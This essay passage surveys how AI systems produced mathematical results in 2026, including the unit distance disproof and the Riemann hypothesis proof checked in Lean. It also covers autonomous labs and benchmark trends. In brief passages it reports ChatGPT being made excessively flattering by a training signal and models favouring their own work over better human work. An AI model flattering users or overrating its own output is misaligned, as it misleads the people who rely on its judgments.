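A much better answer came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made 80 years earlier. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof, simplified it and traced where its ideas came from.

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. On a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives more pairs, because each point away from the edge has twelve others at distance 1. Four of these are directly left, right, above and below. The other eight are 3/5 of a unit away along one axis and 4/5 along the other, which gives a distance of 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².

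| Grid spacing | Neighbours at distance 1 | Pairs among n points, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 1/5 | 12 | 6n |
| 1/65 | 36 | 18n |
| 1/1105 | 108 | 54n |

The denominators are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra prime triples the number of neighbours. But a grid that is 13 times finer needs 169 times as many points to cover the same area, and the next suitable primes, 17 and 29, multiply the points by 289 and 841. Each tripling therefore requires a larger increase in points than the last, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

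The disproof changes what gets multiplied. In the simplified version it works as follows.

1. Treat each point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference is a number of magnitude 1.
2. Primes supply such numbers. With complex whole numbers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has magnitude 1. This is the 3-4-5 triangle again.
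3. Erdős's grid gets more of these numbers by using more primes. The new proof keeps a single prime, such as 101, and moves to larger and larger number systems in which that prime splits into more and more factors. The factors come in pairs, and each pair gives a separate choice, so the supply of magnitude-1 numbers can grow exponentially with the size of the system.
4. In most sequences of number systems, the whole numbers become so thinly spread that this gain disappears. In special sequences called infinite class field towers, the thinning stays under control.
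5. Take all the numbers in a bounded region of such a system and plot them in the plane.

Let f measure the size of the number system. The number of points, n, is at most C^f, and each point has on average at least about c^f neighbours at unit distance, where C and c are constants and c is greater than 1. If C were 1,024 and c were 2, each point would have on average at least about n^0.1 such neighbours, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. The total would be at least around n^1.1 pairs, which would contradict Erdős's conjecture.

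In the example that Alon and colleagues worked out, the exponent 1 + ε exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. With an excess that small, n^(1+ε) reaches 2n, the count for a plain grid, only when n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed excess disproves it.

Most of the ingredients were in the literature already.

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
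|---|---|
| Making point sets out of a number system | Erdős's grid, which uses the simplest one |
| Infinite class field towers | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Towers in which chosen primes split completely | Known; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had infinitely many such primes |
| Getting special numbers from small primes that split | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different purpose |
| Using towers to build codes and pack spheres | Lenstra, Litsyn and Tsfasman, and others |
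| Letting the number system grow without limit in the unit distance problem | New |
| Two lemmas that supply many magnitude-1 numbers and turn them into points | New |

Alon and colleagues describe the lemmas as the key novelty. They note that using number systems to look for counterexamples was "not altogether new", but that making the idea work was subtle and most experts probably believed the conjecture. The written reasoning that led to the model's result first points out that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though these might be enormously complicated. It then raises the possibility that this complication is itself a source of counterexamples.

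The model's version was more complicated than it had to be because it used many primes where one is enough. Will Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, noticed this when he read it.

Other evidence suggests that the proof could be derived from existing knowledge. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the same central design and wrote a 22-page draft. Its developers knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, so this was an easier test than the original.

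The disproof is close to what Patel had in mind. Researchers in codes and sphere packing knew about the towers, and researchers in discrete geometry knew about the unit distance problem. A model connected the two and filled in what was missing. This happened in mathematics rather than in medicine, where Patel had looked for his example, probably because people can check a proposed connection in mathematics without running a trial.

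### How Lean checks a proof

Nine mathematicians can check one short proof by hand, but not hundreds of long ones. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check line by line. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation. By late June 2026, Alexeev had guided ChatGPT in producing a complete Lean formalisation of the unit distance disproof.

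An example on the Lean home page proves that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The formal proof has the same parts as any larger project.

1. The author defines the terms. A prime is a number n above 1 that no number strictly between 1 and n divides.
2. The author states the theorem. For every n above 1, some prime divides n.
3. The author gives the proof. If n is prime, it divides itself. Otherwise some smaller number k, also above 1, divides n. The same argument gives k a prime factor, which must divide n as well.
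4. Automated procedures fill in steps that a textbook would skip, such as the fact that a divisor of a divisor is a divisor.
5. A small program called the kernel checks every resulting step against the rules of logic.

People working in Lean can build on a shared library called Mathlib. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics. Until recently, turning a research paper into Lean took an expert a very long time. Taylor and a colleague started using language models for this in February 2026 and had formalised two of their papers within a month. He had taken about ten hours of Lean classes and was, by his own account, probably the worst student. He still knew enough to confirm that the definitions and statements were right, and Lean checked the rest.

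He also uses formal proofs as checkpoints. A long paper on differential equations often has five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Once Lean has checked a part, he can take more risks with the next.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not be what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

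That error is harmless, since nobody will ever prove the faulty statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no number meets both conditions and there is nothing to prove.

The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check, but others rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote, and Xena reported in November that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The strongest evidence that the statement is right, according to the post, is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

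The kernel can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them, and Lean's developers had to publish two accounts of such bugs in August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version of con-leche, written in another programming language, protects against faults in the software that runs the first.

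Even a large amount of correct code may be of little use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### Why a checker makes a fixed body of knowledge grow

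Suppose a model's attempts to prove some theorem succeed once in a thousand tries. In 3,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is correct, but without a checker a mathematician would have to look for it among thousands of wrong arguments. A checker finds the correct proof without anyone having to read the others. This lets an unreliable model produce theorems reliably, and the failed attempts waste only computing time.

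This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran checkers on that 17-million-line proof, and one finished in 28 minutes.

None of this requires new observations, since the axioms already implied everything the kernel accepts. But the theorem is new to the model, which can now use it as a premise in proving the next one. Developers can also train the model on its successful attempts, much as AlphaZero's developers trained it on the moves its search found.

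Mathematicians have shown that the standard axioms are not enough to prove or disprove some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets. Other statements may have only proofs that are too long for any computer. Nobody knows how much important mathematics is still unproved but within reach, though the results of autumn 2026 suggest it is a lot.

### October and November 2026

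On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Some results are full solutions and others are partial. Most took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is very little for a research problem. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

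About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But the code does not always cover a paper's main claim. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found around 38 cases where the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena had no particular reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

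A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as a Lean library. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on this error. The limit is about 550 at one million and grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

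The proof was too long to read, so whether it was accepted depended on the computer check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later for four reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the same one in Mathlib. Several independent checkers, including con-leche, had then accepted the proof.

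Much of the proof relies on old methods. In the 1960s and 70s, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most ten solutions. This method is hard to apply to whole numbers because finding repeated zeros involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

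Alpöge describes the new argument as a descendant of Stepanov's in the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and steered the work towards a comparable situation for the primes. These ideas led him and Claude to replace the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are known operations that carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for primes up to X. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists theta lifts among the existing tools the proof uses, along with Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, both standard in modern number theory.

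One of the starting points for this November theorem was a much less important one that an AI had derived in October. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, begins with that earlier result, from OpenAI's October release, and ends on 16 November, under six weeks later. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, although Mowshowitz thinks many of their forecasts were out of date.

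Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before anyone had a readable account of why. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean code covers these statements, but people still have to work out a version they can follow. Hintikka's two kinds of information don't capture this difference between knowing that something is true and understanding it.

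Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem compares two ways of combining a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out for a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no comparable shortcut exists. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with Lean versions.

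### Whether this is only recombination

A common objection is that models can only remix their training text. The essay *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* disputes this. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the objection more carefully. According to Slashdot, he argued that AI fills in the blanks between existing facts, which he called "manifold filling", and that real breakthroughs need a system that questions its training data, tries counterintuitive approaches and asks unexpected questions.

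Taken literally, the objection about recombination applies to every proof, because a proof combines axioms and earlier theorems according to fixed rules, whoever writes it. Golod and Shafarevich also recombined earlier results. If this kind of recombination doesn't count as new knowledge, mathematicians have never produced any. The objection needs a stricter standard that some human work meets and AI work does not.

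A result could count as new if it combines existing ideas in a way that experts with access to the same ideas had failed to find. The unit distance disproof clearly meets this standard, since the problem had been open for 80 years. It also meets part of Wolf's standard, because the model disproved the answer that was presumably described as likely in its training text.

The evidence is less clear that AI systems have produced new methods, rather than new uses of old ones. The two lemmas in the unit distance proof are new, but one follows a line of argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used. The long chain of theta lifts may be a better candidate. Mathematicians will find it easier to judge once they have a readable proof and can see whether the idea helps with other problems. Credit for that proof is also hard to divide, because Alpöge chose the setting in which Claude's suggestion made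 sense.

The most demanding standard is a new question or concept that changes what other people work on. Erdős and Riemann had already posed the questions in these cases, computer scientists had been trying to separate VP from VNP for decades, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. So none of these results is evidence that a model can choose a worthwhile problem by itself, which was the last part of Wolf's standard.

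AI systems have so far produced less impressive results in research without a fixed question or a checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, including research, and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

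That preference may be the most important of these weaknesses. In mathematics, a model can make a thousand attempts and use a checker to find the best. A model that can't tell a better analysis from a worse one can't improve this way. The comparison with mathematics is loose, because the tasks came from a single organisation and the models differ from the unreleased ones behind several of the mathematical results. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models are already good at combining existing knowledge but need something outside themselves to recognise which combinations are valuable.

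## Questions that only new observations can answer

Whether a new medicine works depends on how human bodies react to it. A proof checker cannot determine that, and everything written so far may not be enough to determine it either.

### When the existing evidence is a tie

If two hypotheses predict the existing evidence equally well, no amount of thought about that evidence can favour either. This follows from Bayes' rule, which for two competing hypotheses is

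odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose a drug has cured an infection in mice, and researchers give even odds that it will work in people. If the mouse results were equally likely whether or not the drug works in people, the likelihood ratio is 1, so studying the mouse data for another year won't change the odds.

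A trial in people can. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment, and three quarters would recover if the drug works. Each patient who recovers on the drug multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each patient who doesn't multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If 16 out of 21 patients recover, the likelihood ratio is

1.5^16 × 0.5^5 ≈ 20

The odds are now 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. But starting at even odds is generous for a new drug, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the same trial would raise the probability to only 69%.

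The argument is valid, but it assumes the existing evidence is exactly balanced, and real evidence often leans slightly one way. Ten independent studies with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would move even odds to about 14 to 1. A model that has read all ten could notice this even if no researcher had. If the studies share a flaw, all ten may provide little more evidence than one.

Two hypotheses can also look tied because nobody has worked out what one of them predicts. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity accounted for the extra shift, and this calculation showed that evidence more than fifty years old favoured his theory.

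### Measurements that nobody had fully analysed

Much of the recorded evidence consists of measurements, and AlphaFold is the best-known case of an AI system learning something important from them. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Laboratories had been depositing measured shapes in a public archive since 1971, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of them, along with a much larger collection of protein sequences. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Biologists had studied the archived shapes one at a time, but nobody had found a general method for predicting new ones from them.

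Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls problems like protein structure prediction "root node" bottlenecks, presumably meaning that solving them opens up many others. AlphaFold's success depended on fifty years of laboratory work. It would have had little to learn from if biologists had published their conclusions about proteins but thrown away the atomic coordinates.

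Astronomers have also made discoveries in telescope archives long after the observations. In 2017 Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 signals from NASA's Kepler telescope that astronomers had already labelled. They used it to search data from 670 stars with known planets, and found an eighth planet around Kepler-90. Its signal had been too weak for earlier searches to detect.

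In a more recent search, described in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude agents looked through DNA datasets for unfamiliar families of proteins. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One was a group of enzymes found in viruses that infect bacteria. The genes for these enzymes sit beside a series of repeated DNA sequences, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

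Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that it is disputed whether the discovery was new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) says that a biologist in Copenhagen and his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. If the team had not published its work, this would be another case of knowledge missing from the public record.

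Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The history of CRISPR suggests how far existing data alone might go toward an answer. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987. In 2005, several groups compared sequences already in databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of known viruses. They proposed that it protected bacteria from those viruses, but confirming this took a 2007 experiment in which bacteria became resistant to a virus after acquiring matching DNA.

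Recorded data can also strongly support a wrong conclusion. In the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running survey of American nurses, women who took hormones after menopause developed serious heart disease at about half the rate of women who did not. The hormones might have protected their hearts, or healthier women might have been more likely to take them. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, and reported in 2002 that heart disease was 29% more common among those on hormones.

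The old data contained more of the answer than people had thought. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, following each woman from the time she started taking hormones. The apparent protection shrank to about 4%, which could easily have been chance. So a better analyst could have avoided part of the original mistake. But Hernán's team already knew the result of the real trial, and without it they would have had much less reason to trust their analysis over the earlier one.

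### Simulation in place of experiment

Where scientists know the laws that govern a system, they can sometimes calculate what an experiment would show. In 2005 the physicist Frans Pretorius used Einstein's equations to simulate two black holes circling each other and merging, which nobody had ever observed. Ten years later the LIGO detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves from a real merger, and the signal closely matched what simulations predicted. But physicists needed the signal, not just the equations, to learn that this merger had happened and how heavy the two black holes were.

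Simulation did much worse at the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires 192 lasers at a target containing a small capsule of hydrogen fuel. Simulations had indicated that a campaign ending in 2012 would achieve ignition, meaning a fusion reaction that sustains itself. The campaign fell far short, and the facility's first shot to release more energy than the lasers delivered did not come until December 2022. The basic physics was not in doubt, but small flaws in the capsule and uneven compression had large effects that the simulations did not represent well enough. Physicists learned from the laser shots which details mattered.

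Even perfect knowledge of physical laws may be of little use if the calculations take too long. Physicists know the laws for the atoms in a protein, but simulating how a typical protein folds takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaFold largely avoids this by relying on measured structures. Something similar may be happening in weather forecasting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, an AI system that replaces the whole chain of calculations behind a conventional forecast. It also finds that the clearest scientific breakthroughs with AI have come in fields with good existing data, more than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. This makes existing measurements more valuable than the exhaustion argument implies, but it also means AI has less to work with in fields where few measurements exist.

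### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems collect their own observations. They divide recent AI history into three eras: simulation, which produced AlphaZero; human data, which produced chatbots; and experience, which is just beginning. Their first example of the era of experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, and Crouse notes that their proposal builds on it. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

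They want to extend this to the physical world. An agent would pursue a goal for months or years instead of answering one question at a time, and it would learn from measured results instead of a person's opinion of its answers. For instance, a health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

AlphaProof is an imperfect example of learning from new observations, because a proof checker gives instant, reliable feedback but no new facts about the world. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with medicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. For example, if someone sleeps better after following an AI assistant's advice, the cause might be the advice, a quieter neighbour or the end of a stressful month at work.

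Another problem is deciding which measurements should count as success. Silver and Sutton suggest that people set a broad goal and that a second, learned system choose and combine the signals that serve it. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how this would work, for example which signal should take priority when two conflict. A health assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend exercise, but it could also recommend drugs the user doesn't need.

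Silver and Sutton accept the objection about speed, noting that a new drug would still need trials, which take time. They see this delay as a possible safety benefit because it would slow any attempt by AI systems to improve themselves. Harm from mistakes is another obstacle. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but an agent that learned medicine by trial and error would injure patients.

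A system that chooses its experiments well needs far fewer of them. Suppose a million explanations are possible, one of them is right, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Then 20 experiments are enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations, while testing one explanation at a time takes about half a million on average. Real experiments are noisier and seldom split the possibilities so evenly, but reasoning can reduce the number of observations a question requires, even where it can't replace them.

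### Laboratories run by a model

Several groups have connected AI models to laboratory machines so that the models can use the results of one round of experiments to choose the next. In one of the largest published examples, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria to get lysate, a liquid that contains the machinery for building proteins. They then add ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids, along with DNA that encodes the desired protein. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another.

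The loop worked as follows.

1. GPT-5 designed a plate of 78 recipes, to be tested four times each.
2. Software rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients and usually left them to react for 20 hours.
4. A machine measured how brightly each mixture glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter glow means more protein.
5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

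The team grouped the plates into six rounds over six months. GPT-5 designed the first round from its training, without any example recipes.

| Round | Recipes tested | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | Adjusted the ingredient solutions after the first results varied too much |
| 1 | 1,656 | Nothing major |
| 2 | 3,586 | Bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
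| 3 | 3,211 | Improved the lysate and DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and a rival team's new paper |
| 4 | 4,244 | Nothing major |
| 5 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide that experts had written |

The lowest cost per gram of protein fell in every round. The best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best previously published one, which cost $698. GPT-5's general knowledge also helped. Before it saw the rival paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that paper's savings depended on. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

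GPT-5's share of the credit for the 40% improvement is harder to determine. About half of the improvement came from a higher yield, 3.04 grams of protein per litre instead of 2.39, and the rest from a cheaper mixture. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new recipes used less of both, which, judging by the published prices, accounts for more than four fifths of the saving per litre. But GPT-5 apparently could not vary these amounts, because the standard procedure, which Ginkgo's staff wrote, fixed them for every reaction. GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients probably helped keep the yield high with less lysate and DNA, though the improved lysate may also have helped.

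The biggest jump in performance came in round 3, just after people changed several things at once. Smith and colleagues also took the rival recipe's yield from the published paper instead of testing it with their own lysate. They don't report how a standard optimisation program would have done with the same number of tests. When they tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly on a standard test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reasonably calls the limitations significant.

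Still, the experiment produced facts that were not in GPT-5's training text, including how thousands of previously untested mixtures perform. OpenAI argues in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is repeating the cycle of experiments, and that automated laboratories can remove it. They can certainly speed up the cycle, since the project tested about 36,000 recipes in six months, far too many for most teams to test by hand. By comparison, DeepMind generated 44 million chess games in nine hours to train AlphaZero, or 36,000 in about half a minute. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and would probably choose better recipes, but the mixtures would still need 20 hours.

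A group at the University of Illinois used far fewer tests. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), Singh and colleagues combined AI models trained on protein sequences with an automated laboratory to improve two enzymes. In four rounds over four weeks, they tested fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme, making one 26 times more active at neutral pH and improving the other's activity on a chosen chemical 16-fold. People had to supply the starting enzyme and a way to measure improvement, so such laboratories are suited to improving known things. It is much less clear how they would handle an open question, such as what Anthropic's enzymes are for.

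Human scientists currently do all of the lab work in Anthropic's own laboratory, according to a company statement quoted by Bot Mutiny. Others are building larger automated facilities. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for a laboratory that will make and test over 300,000 AI-designed proteins in four years, or about $67 per protein if the grant covered the full cost. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that existing facilities can be prohibitively expensive.

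### Whether testing is becoming the bottleneck

If AI makes ideas easier to generate while experiments stay slow, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

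Those numbers support the idea but don't show that experiments limit most research. A quarter of the scientists had a smaller backlog, and only 24% chose physical experiments and data collection as what held their work back most. That was still the most common answer, and it rose to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also recorded scientists' impressions rather than counting actual hypotheses.

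A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if some of them are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not measured the hypotheses' quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Sina gives the example of a laboratory that used to have ten promising ideas a month and could test eight. With AI, it has a hundred ideas and can test ten. If it picks at random, it gets only a quarter more results. If a model can pick out the best ten, the laboratory may learn much more from almost the same amount of work.

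Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, but nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it verifying the AI's output, and almost half spent more than a quarter. Verification may only require reading a proof in mathematics, but it can require running the experiment in biology. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could leave the questions that are hardest to answer by observation even further behind.

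Protein design already has this imbalance. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude took under four weeks to make more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. Whether a designed protein attaches to its target still has to be tested in the laboratory, and Anthropic and a partner company are paying to test over 5,000 designs from a competition. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that some disciplines will speed up much more than others, depending on how far they can remove the obstacles to testing.

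### What a billion users add

More than a billion people use AI, and their conversations provide new observations every day. Developers and researchers already study them. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction.

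These records contain things that people rarely publish, such as the questions they are stuck on, the mistakes they notice in a model's answer and the way an expert fixes a draft. Sometimes they also show what happened when someone tried the model's answer. When a programmer runs the model's code and pastes in the error message, the next model can learn which fix worked. A mechanic who reports that the new part did not stop the noise provides a small observation of the physical world.

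Most conversations end before anyone knows the outcome, though. A person who asks about back pain and never returns may have recovered, seen a doctor or given up on the chatbot. Those who do report back are not a random sample, the same problem that misled researchers about hormones and heart disease. Users also often reward answers for being pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

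Developers can avoid the sampling problem by running experiments on their users. Suppose a company gives 100,000 randomly chosen students one explanation of fractions and another 100,000 a different one, then gives them all the same exercise. If about half of the students get it right, a difference of one percentage point between the groups would be more than four times the typical chance variation. An AI company could run many trials of this size, which would be too large for most schools. But this method works only when the result shows up in the conversation, so it can't reveal the effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

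## Progress since the text was said to have run out

Musk said 2024 was the year AI training used up human knowledge, so two years of results can now be compared with his claim. The results to expect if he was right depend on how running out of text is supposed to affect progress.

| Supposed effect of running out of text | What should have happened since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Progress stops | Test scores level off |
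| Models can't surpass the people who wrote the text | Scores rise, then level off near those of the best people |
| Developers have to rely on training with a checker | Scores rise quickly in mathematics and coding, and slowly where software can't grade the answers |
| None, because text was not the limit | Scores keep rising everywhere at about the old pace |

Two measures cover the whole period, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models, publishes.

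### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, are useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them into one scale. Suppose a 2023 model took only an easy test, a 2026 model took only a hard one, and a 2024 model took both. The 2024 model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, so Epoch can compare the 2023 and 2026 models.

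Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works in a similar way. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Epoch chose the values that best fit all the results, then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. This made the numbers comparable with the main index.

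Epoch AI points out that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 142 on the main index and solved 19% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 nano scored three points lower and solved 8%.

In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record. GPT-5 had scored 24 points lower 15 months earlier, which works out to a rise of about 19 points a year. A rate calculated from two models is less reliable than a trend through many, but neither figure suggests that scores have levelled off.

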